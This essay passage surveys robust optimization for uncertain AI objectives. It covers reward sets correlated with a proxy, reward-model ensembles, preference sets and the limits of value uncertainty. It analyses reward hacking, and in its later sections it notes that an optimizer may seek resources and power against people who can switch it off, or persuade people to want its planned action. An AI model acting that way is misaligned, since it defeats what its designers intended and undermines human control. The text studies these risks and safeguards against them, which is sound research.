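Grid operators protected their schedules long before robust optimization. Perkins and Powell (2017) explain in *Robust unit commitment using the parametric cost function approximation* that American operators plan with a single forecast but add reserve requirements to make the schedule robust. The practical choice is therefore between a reserve rule and an explicit uncertainty set, and an operator can tune either.

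Staff at ISO New England, the region's grid operator, developed the 2013 model with Bertsimas and Sun. An announcement carried by ESIG, an association of energy system engineers, describes the operator as putting the method into practice in its do-not-exceed limits, which are the highest outputs that wind farms can reach without endangering the grid. To set them, the operator takes the running plants as given and looks for the widest range of wind output they can absorb. This reverses the scheduling problem, much as inverse robustness does.

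This use is narrower than the one in the 2013 study. The limits apply to wind farms on the day itself, while the simulated savings came from choosing a day ahead which plants to switch on, so the 5.48% doesn't estimate what the limits save. According to the announcement, the method brings better reliability and sizable savings, but the savings percentages in the study come from simulated loads. Measuring the effect in operation would require comparing similar days with and without the limits, and allowing for changes in fuel prices, demand and the number of wind farms.

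## Experiments with sets of reward functions for AI systems

Grid operators know what they want from a schedule but are unsure about demand and wind, whereas for an AI system the objective itself can be uncertain. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy (the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) to increase its reward. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers use a measurable proxy reward. For chatbots, the proxy is usually a reward model, a second neural network trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer.

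A policy can score well on the proxy and badly on what its designers want, which researchers call reward hacking. This is an instance of the optimizer's curse, because training searches a huge number of behaviours for a high score and tends to find the proxy's errors. A common defence is to penalize departures from a trusted reference policy. Another, which Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues studied in 2023, is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Such an ensemble is a small uncertainty set with one member per model.

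### All the rewards that correlate with the proxy

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) defines a much larger set with a single number, r. Following Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, it lets the true reward be any function whose correlation with the proxy is r across the actions that the reference policy takes. At r = 1 the true reward is the proxy, apart from its scale, and at r = 0 the proxy is no guide to the true reward.

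To state the worst case, scale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Let L be the number of times as often the new policy takes an action as the reference policy does. Two quantities then describe the new policy. Its proxy gain g is its average proxy reward, and its chi-squared distance D² is the average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy. The guaranteed gain over the reference policy is

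rg − √(1 − r²) × √(D² − g²).

Liu and colleagues derive this with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter route:

1. Write any reward in the set as r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × Z, where Z has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with the proxy.
2. The policy's gain under any reward is the average of (L − 1) × reward under the reference policy. The proxy part contributes rg.
3. Treat L − 1 as an arrow of length D. Its component along the proxy has length g, so by Pythagoras the rest has length √(D² − g²).
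4. The worst Z points directly against the rest, which gives the second term.

The penalty therefore applies only to the part of the policy's change that the proxy does not explain. ORPO, the earlier method from Laidlaw and colleagues, penalizes the whole distance D.

The formula fails if the new policy takes an action that the reference policy never takes. The correlation is measured only on the reference policy's actions, so it doesn't limit how low the reward for any other action could be.

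### When the set guarantees a gain

Rearranging the formula gives a threshold. The guaranteed gain is positive only if

g/D > √(1 − r²),

much like the threshold for the council's weights. The ratio g/D can't exceed 1. It must be above 0.92 when r = 0.4 and above 0.44 when r = 0.9.

In an invented example, the reference policy takes four actions equally often, and their proxy scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1.

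| New policy | g | D | g/D | Guaranteed gain, r = 0.4 | Guaranteed gain, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 1 | 1.73 | 0.58 | −0.90 | 0.28 |
| First two actions equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Both policies have the same proxy gain, but the set with r = 0.4 contains a reward under which the first action is bad and the second is very good. A policy that relies only on the first action could therefore do worse than the reference. Splitting between the two actions removes that risk, as diversification did for the investor.

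The second policy is an example of a general method, which multiplies the reference frequency of every action by 1 + ε × its proxy score, with ε small enough that no frequency becomes negative. Then g and D both equal ε, so their ratio is 1 and the guaranteed gain is rε. If every small shift of this kind is available, some gain is guaranteed for any positive r, so there is no inaction threshold.

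Sometimes those shifts aren't available. For example, a chatbot can change its answers but not the questions people ask. If half the variance in proxy scores comes from differences between questions, the ratio is at most √½, or about 0.71, and no gain is guaranteed unless r exceeds 0.71. The designer can avoid this problem by measuring each answer's reward relative to the average for its question and defining the correlation on those differences.

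### Five environments

Liu and colleagues tested their method in five simulated environments where the proxy is known to mislead:

- In the traffic environment, the proxy rewards speed, while the true reward counts commuting time.
- In the pandemic environment, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.
- In the glucose environment, the proxy counts expected patient costs, while the true reward depends on blood sugar.
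- In the tomato environment, the agent should water plants but gets a proxy bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- In the chatbot environment, a reward model with 70 million parameters stands in for one with 8 billion.

The table shows the average true reward, where higher is better.

| Environment | r | Reference policy | ORPO | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
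| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Chatbot | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The robust policy improved on the reference policy in all five environments, while ORPO did worse than the reference in the pandemic. But the robust policy's gain over the reference was smaller than ORPO's by 25% in traffic, 27% in the tomato garden and 35% for the chatbot. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the robust policy, because ORPO's setting was the one that gave the best true reward, which a real developer couldn't observe.

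The worst cases are much less reassuring. They are measured in standard deviations, and the reference policy scores exactly zero. The last two columns compare the ratio g/D needed for a positive guarantee with the ratio the robust policy reached, estimated from the reported averages.

| Environment | ORPO's worst case | Robust policy's worst case | Ratio needed | Ratio reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
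| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Pandemic | −5.3 million | −63 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −1.7 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Tomato | −1.5 | −1.4 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot | −1.8 | −0.1 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The robust policy has a better worst case than ORPO in all five environments, often by a huge factor, but its guaranteed gain is never positive. A developer who required a positive guaranteed gain would have kept the reference policy every time and missed a real improvement in each environment.

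The reference policy was always available, so an exact solution could not have scored below zero. Training must therefore have failed to find the best policy for its own objective. A result from the traffic environment also suggests this. When judged at r = 0.9, the policy trained with r = 0.9 had a worst case of −9,330, while the policy trained with r = 0.3 had a worst case of −22.

These figures also exclude every run in which a policy took an action the reference policy never took. In traffic, ORPO spent about 0.04% of its time on such actions and the robust policy spent none. Part of ORPO's problem was that its network for estimating L was poorly trained. Training that network more thoroughly halved the time ORPO spent on these actions but also cut its true gain by about 40%.

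### How they chose r

The correlation r determines the size of this set, and a lower r gives more protection. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose r. They trained a policy for each of several values between 0.1 and 0.9 and kept the policy with the best worst-case return.

This rule is flawed because it evaluates each policy against its own set. For any policy with a positive proxy gain, the worst case improves automatically as r rises and the set shrinks, so the search is biased towards small sets. Applying the rule also took some judgement. In the tomato garden, r = 0.2 gave a better worst case than the chosen 0.4 on actions the reference policy had taken, but the r = 0.2 policy spent about 200 times as long on actions the reference policy had not taken.

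Liu and colleagues report the true reward at all nine values of r for four environments, and at no single value did the robust policy beat the reference policy in all four. It did so only at 0.3 and 0.4 in traffic, from 0.7 to 0.9 in the pandemic and glucose tests, and from 0.2 to 0.6 in the tomato garden. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate r when nothing is known about the true correlation, but at r = 0.4 in the pandemic test the robust policy scored −19.2, far below the reference policy's −12.0.

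The large losses from a wide set are surprising, because an exact solution for a low r can't do worse than the reference policy as long as the true correlation is at least r. The losses at low r are therefore probably another failure of training, and they show that a set that is safe in theory can still cause harm in practice.

Liu and colleagues also propose estimating r by having someone supply the true reward for a sample of actions. If 100 independent labels give a correlation of 0.4, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.55. With 1,000 labels it runs from 0.35 to 0.45, and the developer could set r to the lower end. This method assumes that people can state the true reward, which they often can't. Liu and colleagues also suggest minimizing the largest regret over all values of r, but they have not tested this.

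*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap in a broader framework. Its method protects a policy against every utility function within a fixed distance of an estimate. The user picks the distance measure, and the method assumes the radius is known.

### Restricting the set to known features

A set that contains every correlated reward includes many that nobody would want. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a narrower set, in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. In the traffic experiment, the features were speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles.

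The narrower set produced positive guarantees. The table shows worst cases over weighted sums of features, again with the reference policy at zero.

| Training method | Traffic, proxy's features | Traffic, true features | Pandemic, proxy's features | Pandemic, true features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Robust, all correlated rewards | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
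| Robust, known features only | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

Neither guarantee held when the true reward used a feature the designers had left out, which was commuting time in one case and political cost in the other. This change did not hurt the policy trained on the wider set, but its worst case in the pandemic experiment was still the lower of the two.

The narrower set also reduced usefulness less. Its traffic policy had a true reward of −675, almost as good as ORPO's, and its pandemic policy reached −9.9, the best of any method. Good features seem to help a lot, provided the list of features is nearly complete. The worst-case weights can also help designers revise a proxy, because they show which feature a policy neglects. In traffic, the policy trained on the wider set was most vulnerable on the distance between vehicles.

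### Ensembles on one scale of pessimism

Developers who train several reward models need a rule for combining the scores. Coste and colleagues compared the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three belong on one scale.

They imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards the lower scores but pays β for each unit of relative entropy between the new distribution and the original one. The worst case is then

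effective reward = −β log(average of e^(−score/β)).

When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing anything, and the result is the plain average. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 8 points and the other two give it 2.

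| β | Effective reward | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Near zero | 2.0 | falls without limit |

At β = 0.5, the variance rule scores the answer lower than any of the ten models did. The plain ellipsoid, which counted a crate as heavier than it could be, had the same defect.

Chatbot training already has a coefficient, also called β, that penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. Hahami and colleagues use the same value for the adversary by default, though they acknowledge that the two need not be equal. This saves the developer from tuning another number, but the default reflects how far the policy may move, and the reward models could be much more or less wrong than it implies.

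### Why ensembles look too confident

All these rules assume that disagreement within the ensemble is a fair measure of its error. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error in the variance estimated from five members at 71%, and their formula implies that reducing it to 10% would take about 200 members. A small ensemble can also miss a disagreement completely. If one in ten plausible reward models would give an answer a low score, there is a 59% chance that none of five models drawn at random will do so. Training makes the problem worse by favoring answers that every member overrates.

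When the members of an ensemble are similar, their disagreement understates their error, which is the faulty-scale problem. If the errors of any two reward models in the ensemble have a correlation of 0.8, the variance across the ensemble is on average a fifth of the true error variance, and adding members doesn't raise that fraction. Eisenstein and colleagues noted that the members of an ensemble can share failures, and that taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging when the ensemble is small or its members are alike. In the chatbot test from Liu and colleagues, an ensemble improved the true reward by 0.15, less than half the 0.35 gain from the robust policy.

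In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models still gave widely varying scores to a single answer about who created Superman. That spread measures the randomness of training and can't reveal a mistake in the shared data.

The method uses the variances of the scores to limit how far the policy moves, allowing less movement towards answers whose scores are unreliable. The limit is an ellipsoid around the reference policy. In a simulation with three possible answers, a policy that ignored the variances ended up worse than its starting point 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for one that used them. The benefit depends on some scores being much less reliable than others. When the variances ranged from 3 to 100, the method cut the variance of the policy's results by a factor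 of 16, but when they ranged from 3 to 10, the factor was only 1.5.

Banerjee and colleagues point out that the ordinary policy may earn more reward when the reward estimates are accurate. Their theorem also assumes that errors are independent across answers, which would be false if, for example, the errors shared a bias towards long answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) explicitly states the underlying assumption that the error in the proxy is bounded by a function that rises with disagreement among models and annotators. Its method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but the annotators were simulated.

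### Sets of preferences

Another approach uses people's preferences between answers instead of a reward function, and builds the uncertainty set around those preferences. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) starts with an estimate, for each pair of answers, of the probability that people prefer one to the other. The set contains all preferences within a relative entropy of ρ from these estimates. The goal is a policy that wins as often as possible against the strongest rival policy under the worst preferences in the set.

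The first test used 60 artificial prompts with three answers each. The first answer narrowly beat the second, the second clearly beat the third, and the third clearly beat the first, so a slight change in preferences could reverse the first result. Policies trained with a ρ of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 improved the worst case on every prompt when the preferences could move by exactly that much. They closed at least 91% of the gap between the ordinary policy and the best possible one.

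An oversized set hurt performance when preferences could change only slightly. The policy trained with ρ = 0.4 did worse on average than the ordinary policy when preferences could move by only 0.05 or 0.1. At 0.05, it did worse on all 60 prompts.

A small set was enough in their next test, which used film-review continuations and three simulated groups of annotators with different tastes. The policy trained with a small set (ρ = 0.01) beat the ordinary one under 98.6% of the sampled mixtures of tastes within 0.05 of an equal mix, and under 84.4% of those within 0.5. Training with a larger set (ρ = 0.15) lowered the first figure to 93.4%. These percentages measure how often the robust policy was preferred, not by how much.

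Three other language models judged summaries written by a small language model. The robust policy won 58% to 73% of comparisons in five of six tests and tied in the sixth. The smaller radius did better with one judge and the larger with the other two. Ahmed and colleagues leave the choice of ρ to experts or users, or to statistical bounds when there is enough comparison data.

### When caution keeps a system from learning

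Caution loses a system more reward when it could have learned something by acting. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, give an example with two slot machines. The records cover only the first, which pays out half the time. The predictions of an ensemble of models trained on those records differ from each other about ten times as much for the second machine, so a system with a large enough penalty for these differences plays the first machine forever. A system without the penalty tries the second machine and then settles on the better one, so it loses slightly if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

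Across 33 standard datasets, the method without a penalty performed about as well as the leading cautious methods and achieved the best results to date on seven. The uncertainty was mostly about how the environment behaves, so these results are only indirect evidence about uncertain rewards. The example also depends on the system seeing its true rewards, whereas exploration could lead a system that sees only a proxy reward to reward hacking.

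### Does early caution make later reward hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, make the stronger claim that cautious early training increases reward hacking later. They first trained three versions of a language model on a fixed set of answers that another AI model had compared, each with a different strength of penalty for departing from the reference policy. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models and tracked the language model's accuracy on school mathematics problems. They measured damage by adding up the gap between proxy and true performance whenever the proxy was higher. This total rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as the penalty increased.

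The experiment doesn't establish the claim. It has only three conditions, and three unrelated numbers appear in increasing order by chance one time in six. The early penalty also set the strength of the penalty in the later training, so their effects can't be separated. The gap was negative most of the time, which by the experiment's definition means true performance was ahead of the proxy. In the least cautious run, the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the calculation divides by a starting score that can be close to zero.

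The evidence also doesn't support their explanation that a strong penalty makes the model's answers less varied and so easier to push into the reward models' blind spots. The measured variety was almost identical in all three versions, and it rose slightly during later training in the most cautious one. Their appendix proves the reverse of the proposition it is meant to support, since variety increases with the penalty in its formula. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with the penalty, from 1.80 to 2.09. This may deserve a proper test, with several runs at each penalty strength and the same penalty in all the later training.

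## Where uncertain values differ from uncertain data

Planners developed robust optimization for quantities such as crate weights, wind speeds and prices. A designer who uses it to choose a set of admissible AI objectives assumes that values behave enough like those quantities for the method to work. There are at least seven reasons to doubt this, some much more serious than others.

### Nobody observes the true value function

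A haulier can weigh every consignment and count how often the lorry was overweight. The designer of an AI system can't similarly check whether a set of objectives sized for 5% failures fails 5% of the time, because no measurement made after the system acts is sure to reveal that the set left out what people really want.

Preference elicitation provides some data for testing a set of admissible objectives. A designer can hold back some of people's answers and count how often the set predicts them wrongly. But this tests what people say when asked, which may differ from what they would endorse after living with the result.

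Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, avoids counting failures altogether. It takes a best estimate and surrounds it with a family of ever larger sets. For a decision d with performance r(d, u) when the data are u,

robustness of d = the largest α for which r(d, u) meets the requirement for every u within α of the estimate.

The council made this kind of calculation for its bus plans. The balanced plan beat the default for all weights within 0.61 of the estimate, while the express plan did so only within 0.41.

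Ben-Haim and Dacso (2024), in *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence*, apply the idea to a medical test that is right for 90% of people with a disease and 90% of people without it. If 15% of the population has the disease, someone who tests positive has a 61% chance of having it. But the 15% is an estimate with a typical error of 5 percentage points. Suppose a doctor can accept an answer for that chance that is wrong by up to 30 points. By the paper's formula, 61% is acceptable as long as the 15% is off by no more than 2.0 typical errors. An answer of 46% is acceptable up to 2.2 typical errors, so it is slightly more robust than the best estimate. If the doctor can accept an error of only 20 points, the limits fall to about 1.6 typical errors for 61% and about 0.5 for 46%. Ben-Haim and Dacso stress that these calculations don't require knowing the correct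 answer.

### Robust only near the estimate

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has repeatedly criticised info-gap theory. *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2010) shows that the theory's robustness model is a simple case of Wald's maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case. The model is also equivalent to an older measure, the radius of stability. *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012) argues that such a measure is unsuitable when the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast, because it covers only values near the estimate. *Review 2-2022* (Sniedovich, 2022) adds that under deep uncertainty the estimate may be a wild guess, and the true value is then no more likely to be near it than anywhere else.

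In an invented example, an uncertain weight lies between 0 and 1, with an estimate of 0.2. Plan A beats the default whenever the weight is below 0.5, and plan B does so whenever it is above 0.05. Plan A has an info-gap robustness of 0.30 and plan B only 0.15, because plan B's failures are closer to the estimate. Yet plan B beats the default across 95% of the range, while plan A does so across only half.

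Plan A is the better choice if the estimate is good, and plan B if it is a guess. This distinction is hard to use in info-gap theory, which starts by assuming nothing about which values are likely. *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013) quotes an objection by Hayes and colleagues that users of the theory reintroduce plausibility ad hoc. Sniedovich's criticism seems right for a reward function that a designer wrote quickly. It is weaker for weights based on hundreds of answers, which give some reason to look near the estimate.

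In robust decision-making, a method from the RAND Corporation, analysts simulate a plan in many possible futures, identify the conditions under which it fails, and revise it. They often prefer the plan that does acceptably well in the most futures, which here would be plan B. But this count depends on which futures they include. If half of those futures had a weight below 0.05, plan B would fail in that half.

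The choice between the two methods may matter less than the dispute suggests. In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012) used both to compare greenhouse gas emission paths and got similar but not identical recommendations.

### There may be no true value function

The weight of a crate is a fact even when nobody knows it. Values may not be like this. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws on proofs from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts with a small population of very happy people and uses four conditions that most people find hard to reject:

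1. Everyone becomes slightly happier, and a huge number of people join whose lives are barely worth living. This is no worse than before.
2. An equally large population in which everyone is equally well off, slightly above the level of the newcomers, is at least as good as this unequal one.
3. Making everyone in that population slightly happier, though still with lives barely worth living, is an improvement.
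4. The original population is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living.

The first three conditions imply that the final population is better than the original one, which the fourth rules out, so no complete ranking can satisfy all four. If a designer admits only value functions that satisfy every condition, the admissible set is therefore empty.

Eckersley suggests using objectives that leave some outcomes unranked. At least two of the comparisons must then stay open, because if only one did, the others would settle it by transitivity. Another option is to give each possible ranking a probability. Every ranking violates at least one condition in a cycle of n conditions, so the n violation probabilities add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more. With four conditions, that minimum is 25%, so a designer cannot keep every violation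 probability below 1%.

The best reply to this objection is that a worst-case guarantee doesn't require the set to contain a true objective. An action that beats the default under every acceptable reading of what people want does so whether or not any of those readings is correct. The objection therefore rules out the claim that a set contains the truth with 95% probability, but it doesn't affect the guaranteed gain over the default.

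It also makes asking people less useful. Someone who accepts all four conditions will give circular answers, and Eckersley points out that a system that learns from such answers must still either violate some of the conditions or build uncertainty into its objective. The allowance for contradictory answers in preference elicitation assumes random errors, which partly cancel as the answers accumulate, but a conflict of principle doesn't cancel. Eckersley lists other options for a system whose objectives conflict, such as doing nothing, choosing at random or searching for a clearly better action, and concedes that none is ideal.

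### One cause behind many errors

Uncertainty sets smaller than the box sacrifice less of the objective because independent errors partly cancel. Errors about values probably have few independent causes. The people who compare a chatbot's answers may share a culture or a set of instructions, and every reward model trained on their comparisons will then have the same errors. If a single cause produces all the errors, the designer needs to protect against all of them occurring at once.

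A shared error that makes every weight too high by the same factor is harmless, because the ranking of actions stays the same. Only errors that favour some criteria over others matter. The designer can count the causes of error instead of the weights, as the factor model does, but this doesn't help much when there are only one or two causes.

A more promising reply is to build the set from views with different origins. *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* (Lempert and Turner, 2020) does this with a simple model of people and a lake. It solves the problem separately for three worldviews, then evaluates each worldview's solutions under the other two. The results help the parties look for strategies that are acceptable by each worldview's own standards. Using views with different origins makes a shared blind spot less likely, but it doesn't restore the saving from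 independence, because the strategy must satisfy all three worldviews and three is too few for errors to cancel.

### No common zero or scale

Value functions have no shared unit, whereas crate weights can all be measured in kilograms. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers a system that adds up the scores of several moral theories, weighted by its confidence in each. If one theory counts in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", the second gets far too much influence. It is also unclear what common scale could cover both utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on total welfare, and deontology, which judges them by duties.

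Worst-case reasoning has the same problem. Suppose two value functions score two actions as follows:

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| First function | 6 | 2 |
| Second function | 1 | 3 |

Adding 5 to both of the second function's scores, or multiplying them by 10, doesn't change what that function favours. But it can change the decision:

| Second function's scores | Best worst-case score | Smallest worst-case regret | Highest average |
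|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 1 and 3 | B | A | A |
| Plus 5: 6 and 8 | A | A | A |
| Times 10: 10 and 30 | A | B | B |

The added constant doesn't change regret, because regret compares each action with the best one under the same function. The change of scale affects every rule in the table. Multiplying the second function's scores by 10 gives it more influence over regret and the average but less over the worst case, because its scores are no longer the lowest.

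The extreme case is a theory that gives every action a lower score than any other theory does. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) shows that maximin then ranks actions by that theory alone. Trimming the most extreme theories prevents this only if the system's total confidence in them is no greater than the share trimmed.

One remedy is to rescale each function so that its worst available action scores 0 and its best scores 1, but then anyone who can add a bad option to the list can steer the decision. In the example, rescaling gives a tie, because with only two actions it keeps only which one each function prefers. A third action can break the tie even if nobody would choose it. If action C scores −2 under the first function and 1 under the second, the worst-case rule picks B. If C scores 2 and −5 instead, the rule picks A.

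Liu and colleagues used another remedy in their experiments, rescaling every reward function to have the same average and spread under the reference policy. The result then depends on what that policy does. For example, a reward function might give −1 for one harmful action and 0 for everything else. If the reference policy takes that action once in 100 times, the rescaled function scores it about 10 standard deviations below average. If it takes the action once in 10,000 times, the gap is about 100 standard deviations. Eckersley describes a similar problem with exchange rates between total and average welfare. A rate that seems sensible today could leave average welfare with almost no influence if the population grew enormously.

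The strongest reply is that one important test, whether an action beats the default under a given function, requires no common scale, because the result doesn't depend on that function's unit or zero. A designer with a fixed list of functions can therefore find every action with a positive guaranteed gain without comparing the functions. If the default scores 0 under both functions in the original example, both actions pass. Choosing between them still requires a common scale, and so does defining a set as every function within some distance of an estimate.

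The designer can leave that choice to the decision makers. *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* keeps conflicting objectives separate, tests strategies under deep uncertainty and shows the decision makers the trade-offs. The designer can also rank the values. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) discusses systems with a separate reward function for each ethical value, and suggests that achieving the task should always rank below the ethical values. A strict ranking needs no exchange rate between values, but it lets the smallest ethical gain outweigh any practical benefit.

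### Optimizers search for gaps

The weather doesn't depend on which cases a grid operator forgot, but training an AI system is close to a search for forgotten cases. As with ensembles of reward models, training can find behaviours that every function in the set overrates.

Ordinary planning has a milder form of the same problem, as the nominal plan for PILOT4 showed. The difference is the strength of the search. The sampling theorems indicate how much this matters, because the number of cases they require grows with the number of decision variables. For a neural network with a billion adjustable weights and a 5% violation level, the simple formula gives about 40 billion cases. It also assumes that the problem is convex, and training a neural network is not a convex problem.

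Widening the set doesn't necessarily help. More money or computing power is useful for almost any objective, so acquiring them could have a positive guaranteed gain across a very wide set, unless losing human control is a harm under some objective in it. Eckersley is more hopeful, and conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. This is unproven, and the exception is worrying because people who can switch a system off threaten nearly every objective it might have.

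A better reply is to limit the search itself. Suppose a system never takes any action more than ten times as often as a trusted reference policy does. Then no harmful action can become more than ten times as common, whichever value function identifies it as harmful. This guarantee doesn't require a set of values, but it does depend on the reference policy rarely causing serious harm. The limit also rules out useful actions that the reference policy never takes. Eckersley also suggests that the system take the action most likely to be best only if it leads the runner-up by a fixed margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

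### Actions that change the set

Loading a lorry doesn't change what the crates weigh, but an AI system can change what people want and what they tell it. Operations research has a tool for the general problem, the decision-dependent uncertainty set. Nohadani and Sharma (2016), in *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, write it as

U(x) = all ξ with Dξ ≤ d + Δx,

where ξ is the uncertain data and x the decision. The matrix D and the vector d fix the set's ordinary boundaries, and Δ determines how far each decision moves them.

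In one example, a traveller crosses a small road network. Each road may be up to 50% longer than its nominal length, but the uncertainty budget allows only one full deviation in total across all roads. The traveller can reduce one road's maximum deviation from 50% to 10%.

| Route | Nominal length | Worst-case length |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 95 | 127 |
| Robust | 97.4 | 110.15 |
| Robust, with one road's uncertainty reduced | 95.3 | 108.1 |

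Reducing the uncertainty cuts the price of robustness from 2.5% to 0.3% and improves the worst case, but the example assigns no cost to the reduction. *Uncertainty Preferences in Robust Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty* (2020) gives the rule that an investment in a smaller set must not cost more than the resulting improvement in the worst case, which is about 2 units of distance in this example.

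For values, the equivalent investment is asking people questions. *The robust selection problem with information discovery* (2025) mentions preference elicitation as a use for models in which the planner spends resources to learn uncertain quantities. Other papers extend the wider idea that decisions can change the uncertainty set. *Multistage Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (2020) lets decisions change the set at every stage, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) applies the idea to sets of probability distributions. Letting decisions change the set makes problems harder to solve. Nohadani and Sharma prove that even the linear problem is NP-complete in general, and *Robust decision-dependent information discovery is harder than robust optimization* (2026) states a similar conclusion in its title for problems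 where the planner chooses what to find out.

For an AI system, there is a more serious difficulty than computing time. A system can shrink a set of values by learning what people want, or by persuading them to want what it already plans to do, and the formula rewards both. Suppose people would judge by one value function if the system took action A, and by another if it took action B:

| | Action A | Action B |
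|---|---|---|
| Function people would hold after A | 8 | 9 |
| Function people would hold after B | 1 | 2 |

Both functions prefer B. But a system that scores each action by the values people would hold afterwards gives A an 8 and B a 2, so it picks A. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves a related result about moral uncertainty. For a class of methods, letting the context change the system's confidence in different moral theories can override a unanimous verdict.

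The remedy is to fix the set before the system acts and let the system choose only what to observe. Operations researchers treat this as a separate kind of model, called decision-dependent information discovery. Fixing the set removes the reward for persuasion from the system's calculation, but the designer must still make sure that the system's questions don't lead people towards particular answers. A fixed set also doesn't reflect it when people change their minds for good reasons, so someone other than the system has to update it.

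### When the default does harm

The guaranteed gain measures every action against the default, so how well it works as a safeguard depends on how safe the default is. Suppose an AI system schedules hospital treatment and, by default, leaves patients in a queue while their cases are undecided. Under one value function, waiting scores −10 and treatment 0. Under another, waiting scores 0 and treatment −1. Treatment gains 10 under the first function and loses 1 under the second, so its guaranteed gain is −1 and the patients keep waiting. Eckersley points out more generally that any decision rule based on uncertain rankings will sometimes break an ethical constraint, if only by inaction.

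A designer can instead minimize the largest regret, which gives the default no special status. Waiting has a worst-case regret of 10 and treatment has 1, so the system treats the patients. But the choice again depends on scale. If the second function's scores were 20 times as large, treatment would have a regret of 20 and the system would again make the patients wait. Measuring from a default avoids the need for a common scale, but it takes the default for granted.

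The designer can at least choose the default carefully. Passing an urgent case to a doctor is a better default than leaving it in a queue, provided a doctor is available. The designer should also score the default under every function in the set. If its score is disastrous under any of them, that is a reason to call in a person, even if no other action has a positive guaranteed gain.

### What each tool needs

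These objections affect some design tools much more than others. The table sorts them by whether they need a probability law, meaning a stable distribution that generates the data, whether or not the planner knows it.

| Requirement | Tools | Main difficulty with values |
|---|---|---|
| A probability law | Violation probabilities, and the budgets and ellipsoids sized by them; sets from statistical tests; conformal regions; sampled scenarios; allowances for random errors in people's answers | Nobody observes the true value function, and errors may share a cause |
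| Only a set | The box; the worst case or largest regret over a list of value functions; wait-and-see decisions; recoverable plans; decision-dependent sets; stress tests over many futures | Someone has to choose the members, and many comparisons also need a common scale |
| Neither a law nor a set of chosen size | Info-gap and inverse robustness; robust satisficing; limits on departures from a reference policy | The result depends on an estimate and a measure of distance, or on a reference policy |

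Without a probability law, a designer can still use a budget of uncertainty and choose Γ by judgement. The robust counterpart is unchanged, but it then shows only how many errors a plan can withstand, not how likely the plan is to fail.
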